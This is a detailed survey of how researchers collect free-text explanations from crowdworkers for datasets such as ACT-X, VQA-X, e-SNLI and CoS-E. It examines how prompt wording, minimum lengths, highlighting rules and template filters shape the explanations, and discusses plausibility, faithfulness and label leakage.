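# Collecting written explanations from crowdworkers: how prompt wording, length rules and banned words shape them

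## What crowdworkers are asked to explain, and what the answers are for

A free-text explanation is a short justification, in the writer's own words, of a label, the answer or class that a dataset attaches to an input. Machine learning researchers buy these explanations in bulk from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers see an input and its label, and are asked to write a sentence or two on why the label fits. The researchers then use the text to train and score models that explain their decisions. What the workers write depends on how the researchers phrase the question, how much text they require and which words they ban.

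In ACT-X, a dataset about human activities in photographs, a worker saw a photograph of a man with the label "juggling" and justified the label by writing that "he has two balls in his hands while two are in the air". *Multimodal Explanations*, the paper by Park, Hendricks and colleagues that introduced the dataset, reports that workers had to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", with the name of the activity in place of "(action)". The researchers also asked them to use at least 10 words and to avoid mentioning the activity.

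The photographs already had captions, but captions serve a different purpose from explanations. The juggling photograph's caption mentions a pink shirt, grey pants and a single ball. The explanation leaves out the clothes and accounts for all four balls, because their positions are what make the scene juggling.

### The tasks and the datasets

The task behind ACT-X is activity recognition, which means naming what a person in a still image is doing. The images come from YouTube videos and cover 397 activities, some of them hard to tell apart. Road biking and mountain biking both involve a bicycle and a helmet, so an explanation that distinguishes them has to mention the road or the mountain path.

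Park and colleagues collected a second dataset, VQA-X, for visual question answering, where the input is an image and a question about it. One image shows police on motorcycles, with the question "Can these people arrest someone?" The answer is yes, and the worker's reason is "they are Vancouver police". Some answers are not worth explaining, since a worker asked why a banana in a photograph is yellow can only point at the colour. The researchers therefore looked for questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for a child under nine. They also took pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, because such pairs show whether an explanation draws on the image or only on the type of question.

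In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it undecided (neutral). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a large existing dataset of such pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

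Researchers could instead ask workers for highlights, the words of the input that matter most for the label. Highlights are quick to collect, but they cannot supply a fact that the input lacks. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, gives another contradiction from e-SNLI as an example. A race dog is running on a track in the premise and around its owner's yard in the hypothesis. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the free-text explanation adds that people do not usually have a race track in their yard.

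Two more datasets, CoS-E and ECQA, cover commonsense question answering, which uses multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CoS-E in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the worker's explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

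| Dataset | Task | Size | Explanations per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT-X | Activity recognition | 18,030 images | 3 |
| VQA-X | Visual question answering | 32,886 question-answer pairs on 28,180 images | 1 for training, 3 for validation and test |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | about 569,000 sentence pairs | 1 for training, 3 for validation and test |
| CoS-E | Commonsense question answering | 8,560 questions (version 1.0) or 10,962 (version 1.11) | 1 |
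| ECQA | Commonsense question answering | 10,962 questions | 1 |

The datasets differ in size, task, labels and writing rules, so a contrast between, say, ACT-X text and e-SNLI text rarely has a single identifiable cause. Few researchers have run a controlled comparison that keeps the items and workers the same and changes only one rule.

### Three uses of the text

Wiegreffe and Marasović find that researchers use human explanations in three ways: as an additional training signal for the task itself, as examples for training models to explain, and as a standard for judging the explanations that models write.

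Researchers add explanations to training data in the hope that a model will learn more from a reason than from a label alone. Rajani and colleagues tested this with BERT, an early pretrained language model. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got 63.8% of the development questions right. Adding the workers' explanations during training, but not during evaluation, raised accuracy to 65.5%. Camburu and colleagues saw no such gain on natural language inference, where test accuracy was 84.01% for the plain model and 83.96% for the version that also learned to write explanations. The two experiments differ in task, model and method, so they do not show that CoS-E has the better explanations, but they suggest that any benefit from training on explanations is modest.

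Explanation models, which write explanations for their own or given answers, depend more directly on the workers' text. Park and colleagues trained one on ACT-X and VQA-X. One part predicts the answer from the image and the question, if there is one. Another part, trained on the workers' explanations, generates an explanation word by word from the image, the question and that answer. The workers' text is such a model's only source for what an explanation should look like, so the model can learn the habits that the instructions produced as well as the content.

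Researchers score a model's explanation by comparing it with one or more reference explanations, which people wrote for the same item. The comparison is often automatic, using measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. People justify the same label in different ways, so a good explanation can score poorly against a single reference. This is why VQA-X and e-SNLI have three explanations per item in their validation and test portions and only one in training.

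### Justifying a label and describing a model

Almost all of these workers wrote a case for a label that somebody else had chosen. They were shown the ground-truth label, which the dataset treats as correct, and asked to explain it. The CoS-E prompt somewhat obscures this. Rajani and colleagues gave workers the ground-truth answer but asked them, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the dataset's answer, and the workers had no model to inspect.

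Workers can justify a label without agreeing with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that when a worker is unsure of the label, the explanation is at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that people can explain even wrong labels. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label is right or that the worker found it convincing.

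LiveNLI is an exception. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had at least ten people label each of 122 sentence pairs and explain the labels they chose. In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain about the heat. The researchers would have had no reason to expect the third explanation if they had given annotators "contradiction" as the correct label.

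Even when annotators choose the label themselves, they may construct their reason for it afterwards. Tan cites classic work in psychology which found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate.

What a model can learn from this data therefore needs careful description. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the ACT-X paper, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A justification explanation discusses evidence that supports a decision, such as "This person is skiing because he is on a snowy hill wearing skis." An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its decision, for example by reporting that it concentrated on a particular region of the image. The ACT-X workers could write only justifications, because they were shown the photograph and the label but nothing about a network.

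The researchers became more cautious about their model between the two versions. In 2016 they counted it as partly introspective because it also displays the image regions it weights most heavily. In the later paper they describe what they train as justification systems and compare the output to one person explaining another's actions. They concede that an engineer debugging a system may get little from a justification, but they still consider working out why one would call something a calico cat a basic AI problem in its own right.

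### Plausibility, faithfulness and label leakage

Researchers now describe the same divide as one between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Camburu and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, but did so partly from words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". If the classifier came with the explanation "the text discusses scripture", most readers would accept it, even though it would be unfaithful. "The header contains the word Posting" would be more faithful, but most readers would find it absurd.

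Training on human explanations pushes a model towards plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this does not guarantee the explanations are faithful to how the model reached its answer. Human judges cannot guarantee it either, they argue, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In one error that Park and colleagues show, their model labelled a photograph "vacuuming" when the correct label was "painting inside house", and explained that the man was standing in a living room and pushing a vacuum cleaner. They count it in the system's favour that the explanation matches the prediction. But the part of the system that writes the explanation receives the predicted answer as an input, so it could write about vacuum cleaners whatever had caused the wrong prediction.

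Scoring a model's explanations against human-written references can even reward the wrong behaviour. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, imagine a model that predicts B where the dataset's label is A. The human reference supports A, so the model gets a higher BLEU score if its explanation also supports A, against its own answer. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that comparison with human-written explanations nonetheless remains a common way to assess plausibility. Sun treats how to measure faithfulness as an open problem, and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its reader achieve some goal, as a property to test separately.

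An explanation leaks its label if someone can recover the label from the explanation without seeing the input. The most obvious way is to include the label itself. Hase and colleagues give an example in which "exhaustion" is the answer to a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and a model explained that people who run too hard are likely to be "exhausted". A paraphrase can also leak the label. The ACT-X worker never wrote "juggling", but a reader would probably guess it from the description of two balls in the hands and two in the air.

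The wording of an explanation sometimes reveals the label by itself. If a worker writes that the park cannot be empty of people when a woman is in it, a reader can tell that the label is contradiction without seeing either sentence in the pair. But Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" could support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the pair it accompanies.

Hase and colleagues stress that leakage does not make an explanation bad, because a good reason for an answer often points straight to it. Explanations can also be bad without leaking the answer. In one CoS-E question about when people buy more products, the correct choice is "economic boom". The worker wrote only "being able to use", a copy of one of the wrong choices that neither reveals the correct answer nor explains it.

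## Wording the question

Researchers ask for free-text explanations in three main ways. In a because-completion, as in ACT-X, the worker finishes a sentence that already contains the label. With a direct question, the researcher asks why the label is right. With an open request, the researcher asks only for an explanation, in any form.

For VQA-X, Park and colleagues asked workers for a sentence or clause that could follow "because". Rajani and colleagues asked CoS-E workers directly why the "predicted output" was the most appropriate answer. WinoWhy, a 2020 dataset about what pronouns refer to, asked workers to write how they would decide that a pronoun meant one candidate and not another, and advised them, "Don't try to be overly formal, simply write what you think." A 2019 study of video games used a shorter prompt, "Please explain your action", and players spoke their answers into a microphone.

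Tan reproduces many of the instructions given to crowdworkers in an appendix, but could not work out the exact question asked in eight of the 18 papers that collected free text. Most claims about how wording affects free text come from comparing the known prompts with the answers, in datasets that also differ in other ways, while the controlled experiments concern highlights.

### What each wording takes for granted

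The ACT-X sentence begins "I can tell the person is doing (action)", which states the activity as a fact. A worker who thinks the label is wrong cannot finish the sentence honestly. The words "I can tell" also narrow the meaning of "because". "The man is juggling because" could end with "he wants to impress his friends", which is a reason for juggling. "I can tell the man is juggling because" has to end with something an observer could notice. The wording therefore calls for evidence rather than an account of how the worker reached a decision.

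The VQA-X prompt did not include "I can tell", so workers could give either a cause or a sign. "They are Vancouver police" is both. Being police is the reason the people on the motorcycles can arrest someone, and the word "police" on the motorcycles is how an observer knows. For another VQA-X image, the question was "What is the person doing?", the answer was "snowboarding", and the worker's explanation was "they are on a snowboard in snowboarding outfit". This explanation mentions real evidence, but it also repeats most of the answer. Workers can easily do this when they complete a sentence after "because", since almost any true clause will fit grammatically.

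The CoS-E workers also had to take the label as correct. The wording presented the dataset's answer as a model's prediction, but there is little sign that workers speculated about a model as a result. One question asks why people could not understand a drunk man, with the choices "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". The worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

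The words "most appropriate" may have had more effect, because they prompt workers to compare the choices. Rajani and colleagues noticed that many explanations mention a wrong choice, and that the workers who wrote them had argued by elimination. They took this as a sign that the questions are hard even for people. The wording could also be the cause, and we cannot separate the two using this dataset because every worker saw the same wording.

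An open request assumes less about the answer, but researchers may have to discard more of the answers they get. WinoWhy collected 1,365 reasons and had five further annotators judge each one. It kept a reason only if at least four found it plausible, which left 992. Other datasets might have lost as many explanations under the same test.

A prompt can also let workers reject the label. Kutlu and colleagues, who studied judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search, used the prompt "Please describe in words why you agree or disagree with Tom's decision", according to a table of such studies from Utrecht University. Like the CoS-E workers, these workers were given somebody else's decision, but they could say it was wrong.

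### Circular answers

Prompts that ask workers to complete a sentence after "because" seem likely to produce answers that merely restate the label. In *CLEVR-X*, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) found numerous explanations of the form "x because x" in e-SNLI-VE, a dataset in which people judge whether an image supports a sentence. In their example, the sentence is "A woman is holding a child", the label is entailment, and the explanation is "If a woman holds a child she is holding a child." They give no count, so it is unclear how common such answers are.

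Most of the e-SNLI-VE explanations come from e-SNLI, whose workers compared two sentences and never saw the image. Some of the circularity may therefore come from reusing their explanations with images. If the original premise said that a woman holds a child, the explanation at least connected that sentence to the other one, but this connection is lost when a photograph replaces the premise.

The e-SNLI instructions that Tan reproduces contain no sentence to complete. They encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip wording shared by the premise and hypothesis. Workers still wrote circular answers. In one pair, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation is, "The men are attending the festival." The direct question in CoS-E had similar results. Rajani and colleagues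 had to delete explanations that said only that the answer was the one correct or obvious option.

The label probably matters more than the grammar of the prompt, since there is little to explain when a hypothesis merely repeats part of the premise. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) measured how varied the words were in explanations of each label. Explanations of entailment were the least varied and explanations of neutral the most, in both LiveNLI and e-SNLI. LiveNLI's annotators were explicitly told not to repeat the sentences, so the pattern held even though the instructions were worded quite differently.

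People also use "because" without being told to. Tan's appendix includes a 2020 project on edited images that required annotators to separate their answer from their reason with "because" or "since". The researchers found that the vast majority did so unprompted. Replacing a because-completion with a question would therefore not remove the construction from the data. A researcher who wants fewer circular answers probably needs a rule about content.

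### Different questions, different kinds of explanation

Tan argues that "why is this input assigned this label?" is too open a question to put to workers. One truthful answer is that somebody supplied the label in order to train a classifier. Researchers therefore ask narrower proxy questions. In Tan's view these collect different kinds of explanation, which researchers should not treat as interchangeable. Tan distinguishes three kinds by the information they contain:

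- A proximal mechanism gives part of the reasoning that leads from the input to the label. In one of Tan's examples, the input is a passage about the album *No Way Out*, and the claim is that the album came out in 1997. The explanation says that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and that the date belongs to "released", so the claim follows.
- Evidence identifies the relevant part of the input, in this case the first two sentences of the passage, without saying how it supports the claim.
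- A procedure is a rule that someone could apply to new inputs. For the task of finding married couples in text, Tan's example is that the words "and his wife" stand between the two names.

Tan matches evidence with highlights and lists ACT-X, CoS-E and e-SNLI under proximal mechanisms. That category fits some of their explanations well. The e-SNLI worker's remark that holding a stick implies using hands states the link between the two sentences. The CoS-E worker's remark about drunk people gives a general fact that connects the question to the answer.

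The ACT-X explanation of juggling is harder to classify. It describes where the balls are and relies on the reader to know what juggling is, so it is closer to evidence put into words. That is a reasonable response to a sentence beginning "I can tell", and it supports Tan's view that the proxy question affects the kind of answer people give.

An explanation can also have the form of a mechanism without being a valid one. In another e-SNLI pair, the premise is that bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. This explanation uses the word "implies", but its conclusion is not the hypothesis. The three kinds help sort individual explanations, but a reader cannot tell from the prompt alone which kind a dataset contains.

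Some labels also lack evidence by definition. Tan cites a study in which students highlighted the parts of online comments they considered personal attacks. A comment without an attack has nothing to highlight, so the question makes sense for only one of the two labels. ACT-X avoids this problem because every label names something a person in the photograph is doing.

### What people write in an open text box

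In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues studied what people write about photographs when they have few constraints. They recruited 75 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each of them 20 photographs. Each of four concepts (crossroads, eating, nightstand and old) had five photographs, three that showed the concept and two that did not. Participants answered whether the concept was present, with "unsure" as an option, and then explained their choice in a text box. They had to spend at least a minute on each explanation.

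The 1,500 explanations averaged 29 words and ranged from 1 to 114. Of these, 26% cited objects or attributes that were not in the photograph. This happened more often when the concept was absent, in which case a missing object can be evidence for the label. One participant wrote, "This is a dining room. There are no nightstands in dining rooms."

The participants also mixed several kinds of explanation. A general definition of the concept appeared in 26% of the explanations, such as "A nightstand is a small table placed beside a bed". In 18%, participants described how they had reached the decision. One looked right and saw a desk, then looked left and saw a lamp. This recounts one person's search and gives no rule for the next photograph, so it is not a procedure in Tan's sense. Another 40% of the explanations gave evidence without explicitly connecting it to the concept, as the ACT-X explanation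 of juggling did.

The prompt told participants that they were teaching a computer, which probably influenced their answers. Afterwards, 77% said they would have explained the label differently to a human, and 19% said they would have checked whether the person understood the concept. These are guesses about their own behaviour, since Newman and colleagues did not run a version with a human audience. If a project's explanations are meant for human readers, it may help to tell workers so.

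The results do not show that the ACT-X wording would have reduced the number of absent objects, because Newman and colleagues used different photographs, included negative labels, and let participants choose the label.

### Controlled experiments on highlights

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested seven different instructions on the same items. The items were 100 film reviews from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, and 100 questions from CoS-E. Under each instruction, three Mechanical Turk workers, screened for quality, saw each item with its correct label and marked the words that were important for that label. Because the workers marked words instead of writing explanations, the experiment does not directly show how instructions affect free text.

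Four of the instructions were deliberately vague. Each asked for either "words" or "parts" of the text, and specified either those that supported the label or those that were critical for predicting it. A fifth asked workers to consider, for each word, whether removing it would lower their confidence in the label. The last two repeated one of the vague instructions and added four worked examples, which marked either single words or longer spans.

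| Instruction | SST-2: words marked | SST-2: stop words among them | CoS-E: words marked | CoS-E: stop words among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words that support the label | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts that support the label | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
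| Examples marking single words | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Examples marking longer spans | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

The four vague wordings had no consistent effect. Of these, "words critical for predicting" the label produced the shortest highlights on SST-2 and the longest on CoS-E. The removal test produced shorter highlights than any of them on both datasets, with the fewest stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). Workers also marked more words when the examples showed longer spans.

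On SST-2, workers agreed most under the removal test, and the examples did not improve agreement. Most of the findings about agreement did not hold on CoS-E, where workers agreed fairly well regardless. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the CoS-E texts are shorter and people's common sense varies less than their taste in films.

The instructions also affected which automatic method looked best. Chiang and Lee compared the SST-2 highlights with the words that five methods picked out as important to a trained model. Integrated Gradient agreed most with the highlights from the removal test, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.42 for the simpler Gradient method. On highlights from the longer-span examples, Gradient scored higher than Integrated Gradient, 0.41 to 0.34. The model and the methods had not changed, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the two methods depending on the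 workers' instructions.

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found less effect from wording. Their 332 participants labelled the same ten film reviews and highlighted words to support their labels. The first phase compared six sets of instructions, two of them from earlier datasets. One of those two asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film, and the other asked for all the words and phrases that suggested the sentiment. Tan had singled out this difference in wording as critical. But the typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instructions, and the differences were not statistically significant.

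The interface made a larger difference. Participants who could drag the cursor across a phrase typically marked 14.2% of the words, while those who had to click each word marked 5.7%. Asking the clicking group for "words" instead of "words and phrases" lowered their share to 4.5% and raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The two studies seem to disagree, but in both, replacing one general description of importance with another had little effect. The changes that mattered gave workers a specific test, showed them what to produce, or changed how much effort the task took. If the same is true of free-text explanations, the choice between "because" and "why" may matter less than what researchers tell workers about content, though this extrapolates from a different task.

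After participants had supported their own label, Sullivan and colleagues also asked some of them to mark words that suggested the opposite one. These participants typically marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the words. Workers who are asked only to support their label leave this evidence out, even when they can see it.

### Giving workers the label or letting them choose it

Researchers usually supply the label because they want an explanation of that label, and supplying it makes the answers more uniform. *ER-Test* (2022) reports a highlight overlap of 0.78 among workers who only explained the label and 0.66 among those who also chose it. More uniform explanations are not necessarily better, since workers may simply be following the same cue. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), another study of highlights, let annotators choose the label and kept a neutral option, so nobody would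 have to justify a sentiment they did not see.

LiveNLI applies the same idea to free text. Jiang and colleagues call an explanation "ecologically valid" when the person who writes it also chose the label. Their 48 annotators could select several labels for a sentence pair and had to explain "why you chose your answer". Anyone who selected more than one label also had to say when each would apply. The annotators wrote 1,415 explanations in total.

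Annotators chose a single label in 83% of their responses, so most of the disagreement came from people reading the sentences differently rather than being unable to decide. The researchers had mostly picked pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so LiveNLI cannot show how common disagreement is in general. But they also included 12 pairs on which all five earlier annotators had agreed, to catch careless workers, and annotators gave these pairs varied labels too, with sensible reasons. One premise says that the original wax models of the river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The earlier label was neutral, but one LiveNLI annotator chose entailment because museums generally attract many people.

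Jiang and colleagues found that people who agreed on a label had different reasons for it in 16 of the 122 pairs. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of that position. Two annotators chose neutral. One pointed out that "most pundits" might mean two out of three, while the other accepted that he had a large following but doubted that air strikes were the reason. A dataset with one explanation per pair would have kept only one of these reasons.

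The LiveNLI explanations are also longer than those in e-SNLI, averaging 28.7 tokens (words or punctuation marks) against 13.3. Letting annotators choose the label may have contributed, but so may LiveNLI's higher minimum length, its more complicated source sentences, and the need for some annotators to explain several labels. Free choice also lets in mistakes, and in six responses the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the sentences.

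Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) took 225 sentence pairs that the original dataset had labelled neutral. Five annotators judged each pair and explained their label, then did the same with a photograph in place of the premise. The amount or pattern of disagreement changed on 170 pairs, and the researchers compared the 850 before-and-after explanations for these pairs by hand. Annotators kept both the label and the reason in 234 cases, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157.

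Annotators in this study were usually confident even when they disagreed. On text pairs where they split three to two, their average confidence was 4.67 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.39 on unanimous pairs. If researchers had given them a single correct label for each split pair, some annotators would have had to argue against a view they held with some confidence.

Other studies compare the reasons directly. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations in natural language inference by type of reasoning, and notes that people can highlight the same words for different reasons. In LiveNLI, for example, three annotators highlighted only "metaphor" in the premise and "simile" in the hypothesis, but each chose a different label because they disagreed about how metaphors and similes are related.

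Annotators can also choose different labels but give similar explanations, as *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports, so people who disagree about the label may still read the text the same way. The paper finds that individual annotators have their own preferred ways of explaining. A dataset that relies on a few prolific workers may therefore reflect their habits as well as the wording of the question.

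## Minimum length, highlighting and template rules

Mechanical Turk workers earn a fixed amount per task, so writing more than required lowers their hourly pay. Camburu and colleagues blame this incentive for the many e-SNLI explanations that stop after a single point. Researchers try to counter it with rules about form, and they enforce some of these with in-browser checks that block submission until the text meets the rule. The simple checks used in 2018 and 2019 could count words and detect copied text, but not bad reasoning.

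### Minimum lengths

The e-SNLI check required at least three tokens, and the CoS-E check at least four words. Park and colleagues asked ACT-X workers for at least ten words but do not mention a check, so the dataset may include some shorter answers. They report no minimum for VQA-X.

ACT-X explanations average 13.95 words and VQA-X explanations 8.64. The ten-word rule is one possible cause, since the same researchers collected both datasets with similar prompts, and some VQA-X answers would have broken the rule. For example, "they are Vancouver police" has four words, and "they are on a snowboard in snowboarding outfit" has eight. But the datasets differ in other ways that could also have made the ACT-X text longer. ACT-X workers had to avoid naming the activity, and it takes more words to describe juggling than to name it. They were also explaining what a person was doing, while many VQA-X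 workers only had to defend a yes or a no. The photographs came from different collections too.

The minimum length also seems to have a limited effect on the average length in other datasets. The table adds the e-SNLI average that Jiang and colleagues reported, and VCR, a dataset of commonsense questions about images, whose rules Wiegreffe and Marasović summarise.

| Dataset | Minimum | Average length |
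| --- | --- | --- |
| ACT-X | 10 words | 13.95 words |
| VCR | 5 words | 16 words |
| e-SNLI | 3 tokens | 13.3 tokens |
| VQA-X | none reported | 8.64 words |

The average e-SNLI explanation is more than four times the minimum length, so the minimum probably affected only the shortest answers. VCR's minimum is half of ACT-X's, but its explanations are longer. These datasets also differ in task and instructions, so the table cannot show the effect of a minimum on its own.

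A minimum length blocks empty boxes and one-word answers, but if it is high enough, it also blocks good short explanations. In one e-SNLI pair, two doctors are performing surgery on a patient, and the hypothesis is that they are performing surgery on a man. The worker explained the neutral label with "Not every patient is a man", which is complete in six words. The ACT-X rule would have required four more.

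Workers can easily pad their text to reach a minimum. The VQA-X worker could have written "they are Vancouver police and they are riding on their motorcycles", which is eleven words long but adds no reason why they can arrest someone. Wiegreffe and Marasović count the 16-word average in VCR as a sign of quality, but length is weak evidence unless someone checks what the extra words add. They also cite better evidence, a separate evaluation that found the VCR explanations highly plausible.

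Workers can also meet a minimum length by copying the input. The e-SNLI check therefore rejected any explanation that exactly copied the premise or the hypothesis, and the CoS-E check rejected text copied whole from the question or the answer choices. A worker can get past an exact-match check by changing a word, so e-SNLI added rules about how to write the explanation.

### Highlighting before writing

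The e-SNLI workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then had to write an explanation using those words. The check required only half of the highlighted words to appear with the same spelling, because Camburu and colleagues worried that a stricter rule would produce ungrammatical sentences. It also required some words that the worker had not highlighted, since an explanation has to connect the key words.

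The label determined where workers could highlight:

- For entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

The neutral rule was meant to stop workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis. A pair is neutral when the hypothesis adds something that the premise does not settle. The premise usually contains details that the hypothesis leaves out, but those details do not make the pair neutral.

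In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a yellow swing and a dark-haired woman in pink and coral pants standing behind her. The hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing. The rule kept workers from highlighting the yellow swing or the pants. The explanation in the dataset is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", which would pass every check if the worker highlighted "mother" and "daughter".

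The instructions also asked for self-contained explanations, which make sense to someone who has not read the pair. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women," which gives a fact about the world, to "It cannot be inferred they are women," which states only that something does not follow. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against requiring all explanations to be self-contained. They view it as a choice that suited one dataset, and think researchers should document such choices so that others do not mistake them for general standards.

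Finally, the instructions required an explanation of entailment to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For neutral and contradiction, explaining one point was enough. This follows from the definitions, since a hypothesis is true only if all of it is true, and a single conflict makes it false.

### The audit of 1,000 explanations

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct), with partial credit for incomplete ones. An explanation that gave one of three required arguments, for example, earned a third of a point. They later used the same scale to grade explanations written by a model. In one example, the premise is that three young men in hoods are standing in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The model's explanation scored 0.33 because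 it contained only the point that the young men are people.

The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Because explanations could earn partial credit, these figures measure lost points rather than the share of explanations that were entirely wrong.

The researchers give two reasons for the high figure on entailment. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often mentioned only one of several necessary arguments. In many entailment pairs, the premise also nearly contains the hypothesis, which prompted workers to repeat the hypothesis as a statement.

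The first reason depends on the grading as well as on the workers. A worker who made one good point per pair would get full marks on every neutral and contradiction pair but lose marks on any entailment pair that needed two, so the entailment figure does not show that workers were more careless on those pairs. As for the second reason, repetition may not always be a mistake, since pairs like the one about men at a festival leave hardly anything to explain.

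The overall figure is also hard to reconcile with the other three. The labels are almost equally common in the dataset, and a sample with a third of each would have an error rate of about 12%. Either the sample contained unusually few entailment pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

### The template filter

During the audit, Camburu and colleagues noticed explanations that simply inserted both sentences into a fixed template, typically "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment and "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral. They considered such explanations uninformative, so they listed the templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and compared every explanation in the dataset with them.

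The researchers compared explanations with templates using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If an explanation was fewer than 10 edits away from a template, they had it rewritten. This affected 11% of the dataset.

Suppose the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The first of the templates above becomes:

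> A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies a man is touching a truck

If a worker had written the same sentence with "he is touching" instead of "a man is touching", the filter would have caught it. Turning "a man" into "he" takes five character edits (two replacements and three deletions).

The explanation in the dataset is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Without final punctuation, it has 60 characters and the filled template has 83. Each edit changes the length by at most one character, so the edit distance is at least 23 and the explanation stays.

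Both the explanation that passes the filter and the one it would have caught assert that leaning over a truck implies touching it, and neither explains why. Dropping "in an orange vest" would have been enough to avoid matching this template, since it removes 18 characters, including a space. The filter therefore detects wholesale copying well but is a poor test of whether an explanation has any content. Camburu and colleagues evidently did not consider the shorter explanation empty, because they chose it as one of three examples to introduce the dataset.

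### Lighter checks in CoS-E

CoS-E workers also had to highlight at least one relevant word in the question, then write a brief explanation based on what they had highlighted. Rajani and colleagues describe checks only for the highlight, the four-word minimum and copied text, and do not mention checking whether the explanation used any highlighted words. After collection, they deleted empty template answers and had new explanations written to replace them.

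Wiegreffe and Marasović found many bad explanations in version 1.11 of the dataset. The misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably because one worker kept pasting it. "Health complications" appears 134 times, including for a question about what you fill with ink to print. Another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together they make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations.

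The sentence about rivers has exactly four words, so it meets the minimum. It would have failed the e-SNLI rule on almost any question, because the question would have had to contain words such as "rivers" or "valleys" for the worker to highlight and reuse. "Health complications" has only two words and should not have passed. Either the check did not cover all of version 1.11 or it did not work as described.

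The two datasets differ in task and workers, so the stricter e-SNLI rules may not be the only reason its text is cleaner. But the rules do fairly directly discourage pasted sentences, since workers who must use words from each new input can't easily reuse the same sentence. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy, but considered them good enough to train a language model.

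### Rewriting explanations for photographs

Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, reused the e-SNLI method after replacing the written premises with the photographs they described. A photograph often settles a question that its caption leaves open, so many neutral labels were no longer right. The researchers judged 30.6% of the labels wrong in a sample of 150 neutral pairs. They collected new labels and explanations only for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets.

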